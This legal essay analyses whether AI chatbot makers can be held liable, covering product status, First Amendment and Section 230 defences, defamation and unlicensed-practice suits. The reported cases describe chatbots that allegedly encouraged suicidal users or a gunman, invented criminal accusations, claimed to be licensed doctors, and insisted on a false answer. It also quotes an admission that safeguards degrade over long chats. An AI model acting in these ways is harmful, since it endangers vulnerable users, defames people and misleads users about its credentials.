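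### Google's and OpenAI's motions

Google faces the same question in California over its chatbot, Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, began using Gemini in August 2025 and later died by suicide. His family alleges that the chatbot's tone changed after he started using Gemini Live, the voice version, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had made clear to him that it was AI.

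In May 2026 Google asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), it argued that the complaint is framed around design but is really based on the chatbot's output. Google said courts have consistently rejected such product claims to avoid the "difficult" First Amendment questions raised by applying rules for tangible goods to ideas. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google also argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability.

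The first argument is strong. *Winter*, *Rodgers* and the video game cases all support it, and *Winter* is a Ninth Circuit decision, so a judge in San Jose will find it harder to set aside than Conway did in Orlando. The family's best answer is to focus on a feature such as the voice. If they can show that the same words became more dangerous when Gemini spoke them in a human-sounding voice, they can challenge a feature separate from the content, as the Snapchat families did with the Speed Filter.

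The point about dynamic outputs is weaker. Strict liability requires a defect that existed when the product left the maker's control, and a reply does not exist until a user asks for it. But the model exists before the conversation starts, along with any tendency that training has given it. Similarly, a driver can sue over tyres even though the skid began only when the driver braked. Google's better argument is that it keeps control of Gemini throughout, which makes Gemini look like a service.

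OpenAI has taken a similar position in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one," in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

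*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) summarises the complaint of Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, supplied information that he used in planning, and had no proper mechanism for passing dangerous conversations to a human reviewer. She argues that ChatGPT is a product because it is generally available to the public and OpenAI itself calls it one. The second reason probably won't help her much, because Judge Kuhl was not persuaded when social media companies called their platforms products.

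The chart cases do not help Joshi much if ChatGPT's information was accurate, because Jeppesen's charts had misled the pilots who used them. *James v. Meow Media* (2002), which resembles her case, also weighs against her. After a school shooting in Kentucky, the victims' families sued the makers of video games, films and websites that the 14-year-old gunman had used. The federal appeals court for Kentucky held that the ideas in those works were not products. Joshi can point out that a film does not answer questions about its viewer's plans. The lack of a route to a human reviewer gives her a better claim, because OpenAI could have built such a route without changing any of the facts ChatGPT gave.

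No ruling on product status in either the Gavalas case or the Florida State cases appears to have been published by early December 2026. Courts will face the same question in other suits. A North Carolina couple allege that Google carelessly released a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued laptops and that their 13-year-old daughter developed a "life-threatening obsession" with it, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The laptop is tangible, but that will not make Gemini a product unless the parents allege a defect in the laptop itself, just as the binding did not make the mushroom guide's contents a product.

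### A Chinese court's answer

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China, which specialises in online disputes, reportedly held that a chatbot was a service and not a product, so a user suing the company that ran it had to prove that the company was at fault. The user had asked the chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered compensation if it turned out to be wrong. The user lost, and the court did not treat the chatbot's offer as a promise by the company.

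The ruling has no authority in the United States, and the facts were much milder than Keller's, because a wrong answer about a campus does not physically injure anyone. But the case shows that if a court treated the model as a service, a company that had tested it and displayed sensible warnings might win even if the model had given Keller dangerous advice. The European Union, by contrast, has passed legislation that expressly counts software as a product.

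American judges have no such statute to apply in these cases, so some may decide the question on policy grounds. SCOCAblog reports that California courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products, and that only one treated the question as more a matter of policy than of fixed definition. A policy approach would favor Keller on the cost of injuries, which a company with millions of users can spread far more easily than she can. It would be less helpful to her on the danger that worried the *Winter* judges, because a company that is strictly liable for bad medical answers may stop answering medical questions.

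## Answering the defence that a model's output is protected speech

Even a judge who rules that the chatbot is a product might dismiss Ruth Keller's claim, because she wants damages for what the chatbot told her, and the First Amendment limits damages for speech. The defence combines three questions: whether a model's reply is anybody's speech, whether users have a right to receive it, and whether a court can award damages for it anyway. Keller can defeat the defence by showing either that no protected speech is involved or that the Constitution allows her claim even if the replies are speech. The second argument leaves a trial judge less to decide.

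### Who is speaking

Neither side in Megan Garcia's case argued that a chatbot has rights of its own. Her lawyers still cited a 1983 appeals decision about Blackie, a cat in Augusta, Georgia, whose owners had trained him to make sounds like words. The judges wrote that the Bill of Rights did not protect Blackie because he was not a person. Character Technologies dismissed this as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote", according to Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

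That leaves the developer and the user as possible speakers. FIRE sees training as the developer's expression and the output as a collaboration with the user, who steers the model with prompts. It adds that courts protect the process of creating speech as well as the finished work, and cites a 2010 Ninth Circuit ruling in favour of a tattooist. But unlike a tattooist, who knows what he is drawing, OpenAI's staff don't know what ChatGPT is about to tell a particular user.

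In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a video game's designers know what they want the player to see, whereas developers build a general-purpose model to be able to say almost anything, including things that none of them has thought of or would endorse. He concludes that the model's answers are not the developer's speech, just as a child's remarks are not her parents' speech. Nor does he think they are the user's speech, since a person who asks a question is not the author of the answer. Salib is mainly concerned with safety laws, such as a ban on models that will explain how to make a chemical weapon. If every output were fully protected speech, the government would have to justify such laws under the most demanding constitutional test.

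TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument in a brief supporting Garcia. It compared free speech to copyright, which does not protect works that no human created. The comparison is weak because the First Amendment protects a newspaper that prints a bare fact, such as yesterday's temperature, even though nobody can own the copyright in that fact.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that a model's output can be protected speech. They think the developer may have speech rights in the output, but they put more weight on users' rights to read what the model produces and to use it in their own speech. The argument about users is harder to answer than FIRE's point about training, because it doesn't require anyone at the company to have meant a particular sentence.

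### Judge Conway's ruling on speech

Character Technologies also relied mainly on its users' First Amendment rights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that the company could assert those rights, in the same order that let the product claims proceed. People normally cannot assert somebody else's rights in court, but there are exceptions for businesses whose customers would lose access to something. Conway compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer.

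Conway then asked whether the users were receiving any speech. The company had compared its Characters to people talking on social media and to characters in video games. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue. Conway wanted to know how the Characters resembled either. In her view, the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech.

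Conway looked for guidance to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case on Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority said that compiling other people's posts into a feed can be expressive. Justice Barrett, writing only for herself, said that an algorithm written to remove posts supporting a certain position carries out a choice made by people at the company. But if the owners just tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful", and a language model decides what that means, she doubted whether any human being had made an expressive choice. Conway thought the Characters' output was closer to the second situation and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

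Conway left open whether the outputs are protected speech, and the company could have raised the question again once there was evidence. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, overstates the decision by listing among its lessons that the outputs "are not protected speech".

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) makes a good objection to Conway's reasoning. Barrett was discussing whether companies make editorial choices when they sort posts that other people wrote. Conway had just said that the rights at stake belonged to the users, who receive newly written text, so it was odd to decide whether they have a right to read that text by asking whether the company had chosen it.

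Keller's lawyers could defend Conway with *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), in which the Supreme Court upheld the public's right to receive advertisements of drug prices but said that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". On that view, a right to listen depends on somebody having spoken. The company would reply with *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether its foreign senders had any rights. Neither case involved text without a human author, so a judge could follow either one.

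The words "at this stage" could matter. To fall within Barrett's first category, a company has to show that its staff made expressive choices. OpenAI's long published guidelines on how its models should respond are some evidence of this. To offer more, OpenAI would have to disclose records of how it applied those guidelines in training, and Keller needs the same records to prove a defect.

Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that such an appeal is available when resolving a debatable legal issue could significantly shorten a case. FIRE supported the request, warning that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It gave the example of a 1997 appeals court's broad reading of Section 230, which hundreds of courts then followed. The parties settled before any appeals court ruled on the speech question,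 so later claimants still cite Conway's tentative answer.

Her order also shows why a claimant might not want to win this point completely. If chatbot output were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, gives the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. Salib answers that outputs would keep some protection because they help people to speak, as a loudspeaker does, and courts already review rules on loudspeakers under a milder test. That would probably stop the ban on criticism. Still, a judge who worries about such laws may prefer to assume that the output is speech and ask whether Keller can sue anyway.

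### A song, a video game and a manual for murder

Speech can lead to liability in several recognised situations, and incitement is the most relevant here. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state can punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Judges later applied this test to lawsuits over films, songs and games, and the claimants nearly always lost.

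Courthouse News reports that Character Technologies cited some of these cases in its motion to dismiss. One was *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), brought by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, including the song "Suicide Solution". A California appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, finding that the lyrics did not order anyone to do anything and that Osbourne had not intended any listener to die.

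In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the families of school shooting victims lost on both free speech and product liability grounds. They argued that years of violent games and films had worn down the gunman's reluctance to kill. The federal appeals court for Kentucky called this a "glacial process" and held it was far too slow to count as imminent.

A First Amendment defence failed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing, and a man followed its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding the murders. A federal appeals court let the case go to trial, holding that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that deliberately helps people to commit crimes. But Paladin had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of its motion for summary judgment, that it intended criminals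 to use the book. The court added that knowing or foreseeing that somebody might misuse information may not be enough for liability. Paladin later settled.

If a court applied *Brandenburg* strictly, Keller would lose. Her chatbot grew more reassuring over seven months, nobody at the company wanted her to have a stroke, and it isn't unlawful to stop taking a medicine. Her lawyers would argue that the test was designed for speeches to crowds and doesn't suit an answer to one patient. Courts let patients sue doctors for careless advice without asking whether it was incitement.

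### A chatbot that encourages a user in crisis

If a young man tells a chatbot he is thinking of ending his life, and it praises his courage and helps him write a farewell note, the company's best precedent for a free-speech defence is *McCollum*. That precedent matters especially in the coordinated ChatGPT cases because it binds the trial judge in San Francisco.

But the reasoning in *McCollum* now helps claimants. The judges distinguished *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) because Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and was not urging on any particular listener in real time. In *Weirum*, a Los Angeles radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and said that the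 First Amendment does not excuse physical injury just because someone caused it with words. A chatbot answers one person, moments after he has described his state of mind, so its output is more like the station's live broadcasts than Osbourne's recordings.

Courts have also upheld punishment for people who encourage suicide. Michelle Carter was convicted of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide when he hesitated. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected her free-speech defence and affirmed the conviction. Minnesota's highest court, however, held in 2014 that the state could punish someone for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging or advising it. If California's judges agreed, the families who rely on that state's law against encouraging suicide would need evidence that ChatGPT had assisted the suicides.

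A company can also say that, unlike Carter, it did not want anybody to die. Under *Brandenburg*, that lack of intent might protect it even where a human who sent the same messages would go to prison. Whether it does depends partly on why the output counts as speech. If the output is the company's own expression, the company should find it hard to deny that it intended what the words evidently urged. If the protection comes from the users' right to receive the output, the company does not have to claim the words as its own, and a judge would have to decide whether a young man's right to receive them outweighs his family's claim. Matthew Bergman, who represented Garcia, told Bloomberg Government that he found the idea of a child's right to receive sexual grooming "repugnant" to the First Amendment.

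In the same article, Volokh notes that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and he does not think jurors should decide whether Shakespeare made it too attractive. He adds that great literature often manipulates its readers' emotions. But Shakespeare wrote the play without knowing who would be in the audience. A court could protect a chatbot that discusses the play, or writes a new one, and still allow damages when it encourages a user who has said he is in danger.

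*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) offers a way to do this. The Supreme Court barred a dead marine's father from recovering damages from a church that had picketed the funeral, mainly because its signs dealt with matters of public concern. The Court said that speech on purely private matters gets less protection, and whether one young man should live through the night is a private matter. Salib's approach would also let the family sue. Under Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's approach, the output would be speech, but the recognised exceptions would still apply. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, likewise says of speech in general that calling something speech does not settle whether the Constitution protects it.

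### A chatbot that gives accurate facts to a future criminal

The company's position is much stronger if the chatbot only told a user when a public building was busiest and the user later attacked it. The answer was true, the information was public, and almost everyone who asks has a harmless reason. Awarding damages would push companies to withhold ordinary facts from millions of people. *Rice* does not help the victims much, since the publisher of the murder manual in that case had conceded that it intended to assist criminals, which no AI company will admit.

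OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave the Florida State University gunman factual answers using publicly available information and did not encourage harm, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) agrees, and argues that the gunman's questions did not obviously reveal a plan to kill.

Law360 reports that OpenAI's October 2026 motion to dismiss also relied on the information being factual, and that Vandana Joshi, the widow suing the company, answers that the First Amendment does not shield its conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled on the speech arguments by early December.

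OpenAI's argument is persuasive for a single question about opening hours, but weaker if the user has already said what he plans to do. A librarian who gave the same answer to a man who had just announced a massacre might be aiding him, even if the answer was accurate. Joshi alleges months of conversation, so the case may depend on what the gunman revealed and whether anyone at OpenAI knew. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack, partly because they had offered the attackers' supporters the same services as everybody else. OpenAI can make the same argument about ChatGPT, unless the evidence shows that it knew about this user.

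Joshi's claim about the lack of a route to a human reviewer largely avoids the speech defence, because it concerns what the company does with a conversation, not what ChatGPT may say. Users might fairly object that they would ask fewer questions if they thought staff were reading them. But this is mainly a privacy concern, and courts in some states already require therapists to warn people whom a patient has threatened.

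Salib's theory would remove the First Amendment as an obstacle to damages in this example almost as easily as in the last one, even though the facts here were true and public, which is a good reason to doubt that a court will adopt it in full. FIRE's approach has the opposite weakness, because it gives little attention to the difference between stating a fact and inviting someone to die. A judge can treat the two outputs differently by assuming that both are speech and then asking whether liability is allowed for each.

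### Section 230 and text that the model composed

The companies' other possible defence, Section 230, covers only content from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An AI company whose model writes a reply seems at least partly responsible for it. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said AI generates poetry and polemics that go beyond choosing or digesting other people's content. His remark has no legal force, but he is the only justice whose view on the point is known.

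Joshi argues in the complaint that the statute doesn't cover answers that a chatbot generates itself (Agraz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*). Bloomberg Government reported in October 2025 that no company had yet invoked the statute as a defence in the chatbot cases.

Two precedents support the companies' argument that a chatbot only recombines what other people wrote. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name on Google and found it directly after the words "indecency with a child", which came from an unrelated court case listed next to his. The federal appeals court for Tennessee held that Google was immune, although its software had cut and joined the text in a way that gave a false impression. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington, DC, held that Google was also immune when it turned fraudulent locksmiths' claims about their locations into pins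 on a map.

This argument is strongest when a chatbot searches the web and quotes a page. It might also cover a user who asks for a false story about a neighbour and gets exactly what he dictated. It is weak for the user in crisis, because nobody else wrote the words that encouraged him. The chatbot Keller used likewise drew on thousands of medical pages, but none of them contained the advice that she could stop her medicine.

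*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) complicates the companies' position. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania reasoned that if a platform's choice of posts is its own speech under *Moody*, it cannot also be information from someone else under Section 230, and let part of her mother's suit proceed. The decision doesn't bind courts in California or Florida, and other appeals courts have protected recommendations. But its reasoning applies more strongly to text that a company's own model wrote. An AI company that calls its chatbot's replies its own expression weakens its claim to Section 230 protection, which may be another reason to rely on users' rights instead.

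Under the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision in *California v. Meta*, a company sued in a federal court in California can no longer appeal immediately when the trial judge denies it immunity under Section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that online services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they can end them. The ruling helps Keller because her lawyers could start demanding the company's safety records while the Section 230 question was still open. It also means that an appeals court may not decide whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers until one of these cases reaches judgment, and most of them settle first.

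## Suing the company as the speaker or adviser

A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal gains little from arguing that its output is not speech. To win a claim for defamation, the tort of harming someone's reputation with a false statement, the claimant must persuade the court that the output is a statement and that the company is responsible for it. Claims that a chatbot practised medicine or law without a licence similarly treat its replies as professional advice. Ruth Keller could try an unlicensed-practice claim but not a defamation claim, because the chatbot's falsehoods were about her medicine and not about her.

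### Defamation when nobody wrote the words

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a Second Amendment Foundation lawsuit against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Then he gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but when he persisted, it produced an invented summary accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. The real complaint did not mention Walters. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, where Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment on 19 May 2025, ending the case without a trial.

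Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has had more success against Google, though only at an earlier stage of litigation. He sued in Delaware over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and of shooting a man in the leg. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (Adams (2026), *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

**A false statement of fact.** Whether words state a fact depends on how a reasonable reader would understand them, so the lack of a human author need not matter. The preacher Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim over a crude parody in *Hustler* magazine because the jury thought no reasonable reader would take it as fact, as AEI recounts. Cason's first ground was similar. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), she held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that ChatGPT was communicating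 "actual facts". ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and that its information predated the lawsuit. He had also seen OpenAI's general warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. The ABA Journal reports that he established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and that he never published it.

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". This is a good objection to relying on general warnings, since a newspaper could not escape liability by printing on every page that some of its stories may be wrong. AEI sees an advantage in Cason's approach because it rewards companies for disclosing their products' flaws. But Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, so the ruling may not help a company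 much when somebody believes the output.

Customers apparently believed Google's output about Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. Several cancelled contracts in late 2024, saying they had learned through Google that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No such lawsuit existed. The false claims appeared in an AI Overview, the summary that Google's model writes above the search results. Wolf River says that none of the sources Google linked supported them (Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*). Wolf River sued in March 2025, and Google moved the case from state to federal court that year. No ruling on whether the overview was defamatory appears to have been published by early December 2026.

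Adams refused to consider Google's warnings at this stage, because nobody had shown which warnings reached the people who saw the accusations. She added that a claimant in Delaware doesn't have to show that a recipient believed the statement.

A defamation plaintiff must prove publication, meaning that the statement reached someone other than its subject. This is easy to prove against a newspaper, but a chatbot writes a separate reply for each user, so someone who asks it about himself proves only that he received the reply. In his suit against Google, Starbuck relied partly on two people who had asked him whether the accusations were true. He also alleged that Google's AI had generated a reply saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to rely on the output of a system he accused of constantly making things up.

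The objection is sensible, since chatbots don't usually have access to records of other users' conversations, and the figure may be another invention. But Adams let the allegation stand because Delaware courts require only that a claim be conceivable, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. Starbuck can now ask for Google's logs, which could show who received the 22 outputs.

**Fault** is the hardest element of defamation to apply to a model. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person must usually prove at least negligence. A company has actual malice only if the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind, and nobody at OpenAI had read the sentence about Walters before Riehl did.

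Walters therefore argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would invent things. Cason's second ground was that he had not proved fault of either kind. She said his theory would impose strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake however much care it had taken. He had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, is scathing about the lawsuit but points out a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, which is that the company is so large that it more or less sets that practice.

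Starbuck has a better argument because he complained first. He had written publicly to Google and its executives about earlier falsehoods in 2023 and 2024, and its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 outputs came on 14 August. If the letters identified the same accusations, he can ask which employees read the letters and whether they could have stopped the model from repeating the accusations. But the letters are not yet in evidence, and a model can invent something new each time, so Google could not predict a false accusation of a shooting from a warning about a made-up assault.

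He also alleges that Google's AI generated text admitting a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him. Adams called this theory "sensational" but would not rule it out without evidence.

**Damage.** Cason's third ground was that Walters had admitted suffering no actual loss. He also could not get punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Starbuck alleges that he fears attacks on himself and his family, and Adams held that emotional distress was enough for now. Wolf River has the most straightforward evidence, from customers who cancelled contracts and said why. According to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, its executives also tried and failed to correct the falsehoods through Google's own tools, which could help to prove fault.

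A lawyer looking for a defamation test case would probably choose Wolf River over Starbuck or Walters. Starbuck's ruling decided very little about AI, because Google assumed for its motion that a model's output can be defamatory and Adams took no position on the question. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, according to his brief in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), but he lost sixteen months later. Starbuck's earlier suit, over what Meta's chatbot said about him, settled after four months (Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026)).

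### German courts skip the question of fault

German claimants can avoid the hardest of these elements by asking for an order to stop instead of damages. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on X that a German association received a large share of its money from the federal government. The association denied receiving any public money, and the operator of the account offered no evidence against this. That September, Hamburg's regional court banned the statement in an interim order, with a fine of up to €250,000 for violations (LG Hamburg, 2025). The judges held that the operator had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them on its account. They also thought users would give Grok's posts extra weight because Grok describes them as based on facts. Cason had treated a chatbot's description of itself as a reason for readers to doubt it.

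The Hamburg court issued its short order without a hearing. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, gave much fuller reasons on 28 May 2026. Two publishers had complained that a search for one of their names with the word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began "Yes" and accused them of trapping customers in subscriptions. The model had apparently confused them with other businesses. The first source the overview listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

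Google argued that it was only showing other people's information and had not adopted it. The court disagreed because the overview used its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never said anything about them. Without a claim against Google, the publishers would have had no remedy.

The judges were also not persuaded by the argument that users could check the links. Many people read only a newspaper's headlines, and German law holds the publisher liable for a headline that is false by itself. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everybody had to check it.

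Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it would appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that in another case that May, a higher court in Hamm based similar liability on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Germany's highest civil court may therefore rule on such liability before any American appeals court does. German rulings will be of limited help to American claimants. American judges are reluctant to ban statements in advance, especially before trial, so most claimants sue for damages and have to prove fault.

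### Practising without a licence

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in state court on 5 May 2026. The state alleges that the company's chatbots present themselves as licensed medical practitioners and give users supposed licence numbers, Law360 reports. The company could answer that its Characters are fictional, and that an actor who plays a surgeon is not practising surgery. But a licence number is a specific factual claim, and a sick user may not treat the conversation as fiction. No ruling appears to have been published by early December.

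Nippon Life, an insurer, makes a similar claim about the practice of law. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against it, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and it answered that he was. She fired him and went back to court with filings ChatGPT had helped draft. In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI in Chicago for practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre to abuse the courts (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*).

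Much of the case may depend on the difference between legal information, which anyone can give, and legal advice. A website that explains what a settlement does gives information. ChatGPT allegedly assessed Dela Torre's own settlement and drafted her documents, which looks more like advice. Pierga compares this with a Minnesota ruling that a lawyer who gives advice that a reasonable person would rely on has taken on a client. The comparison is imperfect because the Minnesota test assumes the adviser is a lawyer.

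In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It called ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid" and said users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. No decision on the motion appears to have been published.

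Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Pierga quotes, thinks Nippon's case is really about product liability, because OpenAI built a system that did not refuse to give such advice. Switching to that theory would be risky for Nippon, because strict product liability generally covers injury to people or damage to other property, and Nippon's loss is financial. As an insurer that spent money on lawyers, Nippon probably has to treat the output as advice.

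Keller's injury is physical, so she can sue over a defective product. She could also sue for careless advice, the theory on which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake about fares. A claim that the chatbot practised medicine without a licence would be harder, unless it had presented itself as a doctor.

### Can the output be both a product and a statement?

Some claimants already make both arguments. In a single complaint, the parents of the 19-year-old student who died of an overdose accuse OpenAI of supplying a defective product and of practising medicine without a licence. American courts let claimants plead inconsistent theories and see which one the evidence supports, but it is less obvious that the law should accept both theories about the same words.

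One argument for treating a model's output as both a product and speech is that the two labels apply to different legal questions. A product claim depends on whether something a company sold was unsafe, while a defamation claim depends on whether words damaged a reputation. The flight charts in the Jeppesen cases consisted almost entirely of statements, and courts still held that they were products. If one of those charts had falsely called an airport's manager a smuggler, the manager could have sued for libel without weakening the pilots' claims.

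The objection is that each label gives the defendant different protections, and claimants could avoid those protections by choosing a different label. If Walters had been able to sue over ChatGPT as a defective product, he would not have needed to prove actual malice. The Supreme Court rejected a similar move in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Falwell had lost on libel but won damages for emotional distress over the same parody. The justices unanimously reversed the award because a public figure cannot avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress instead of libel.

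That decision suggests a workable limit. A court could apply defamation's fault rules whenever the harm is to reputation, whatever the claimant calls the output, and reserve product law for physical injuries. Keller could then call the chatbot a product without weakening Wolf River's claim. She would still have to answer the separate argument that damages for her injury would punish protected speech.

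Companies also risk taking inconsistent positions. Google told the Munich court that the overview was not its own statement. OpenAI told the Chicago court that ChatGPT is a tool without knowledge or skill, and says in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product. These positions can all be true if a chatbot is a service that produces text nobody at the company wrote. But they make it harder for either company to claim the output as its own expression, because it would have to show that its staff made expressive choices, which Judge Conway could not find in *Garcia*. If a company disclaims the words in a defamation case, the next claimant can quote that disclaimer against it on this point.

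The company can fall back on its users' right to receive information, which doesn't depend on authorship. That argument is weaker for a false accusation of embezzlement than for a true answer about a medicine. It also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's successful defence against Walters, because it is harder to argue that the public depends on ChatGPT for information if a reasonable user should doubt what it says.

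Keller's lawyers could use these statements to embarrass a defendant but probably not to bind it. A court can stop a party from contradicting itself in a later case, but usually only if the party persuaded an earlier court to accept the first position. Google's argument failed in Munich, and OpenAI's motion in Chicago appears to be undecided. OpenAI did persuade Cason that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. But Riehl, unlike most users, had just seen ChatGPT fail to open a link, so OpenAI could still tell another judge that most users have good reason to trust it.

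## Establishing a duty of care and a defect

Even if Ruth Keller defeats the free-speech defence, she must still prove either that the company owed her a duty of care and broke it, or that its product was defective. The judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury usually decides whether the product was defective. Keller should have little trouble establishing a duty because she was using the chatbot when it misled her, but a stranger whom a user attacks may have no negligence claim.

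### California's default rule

Since 1872, section 1714 of California's Civil Code has made everyone responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. A company therefore owes a duty of care by default to anyone it puts at risk, and must persuade the judge to make an exception. Judges decide whether to do so by weighing factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), where a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap that his host knew about.

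In the California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), Justice Groban restated seven factors that courts weigh when deciding whether a defendant owes a duty of care. Three concern foreseeability: whether the harm was foreseeable, how certain it is that the claimant suffered it, and how closely it is connected to the defendant's conduct. The other four are moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and insurance. Judges assess foreseeability from the information available at the time, but they look ahead when they consider the burden.

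Judges also decide duty for a whole category of cases at once. A judge would ask whether careless chatbot design is likely enough to hurt users in crisis, not whether OpenAI should have foreseen Adam Raine's death. This makes duty a good but risky subject for a plaintiff's test case, since an exception to the duty would protect every company in the category.

### A user in crisis

If a man tells a chatbot over several weeks that he is suicidal and it eventually encourages him, the foreseeability of the harm supports his claim. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Mall, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI gave the example of a model that first points to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, offers an answer that breaks its rules. The company published this in August 2025, so it helps people injured afterwards more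 than it helps the Raines, whose son had died that April. They would need earlier internal records.

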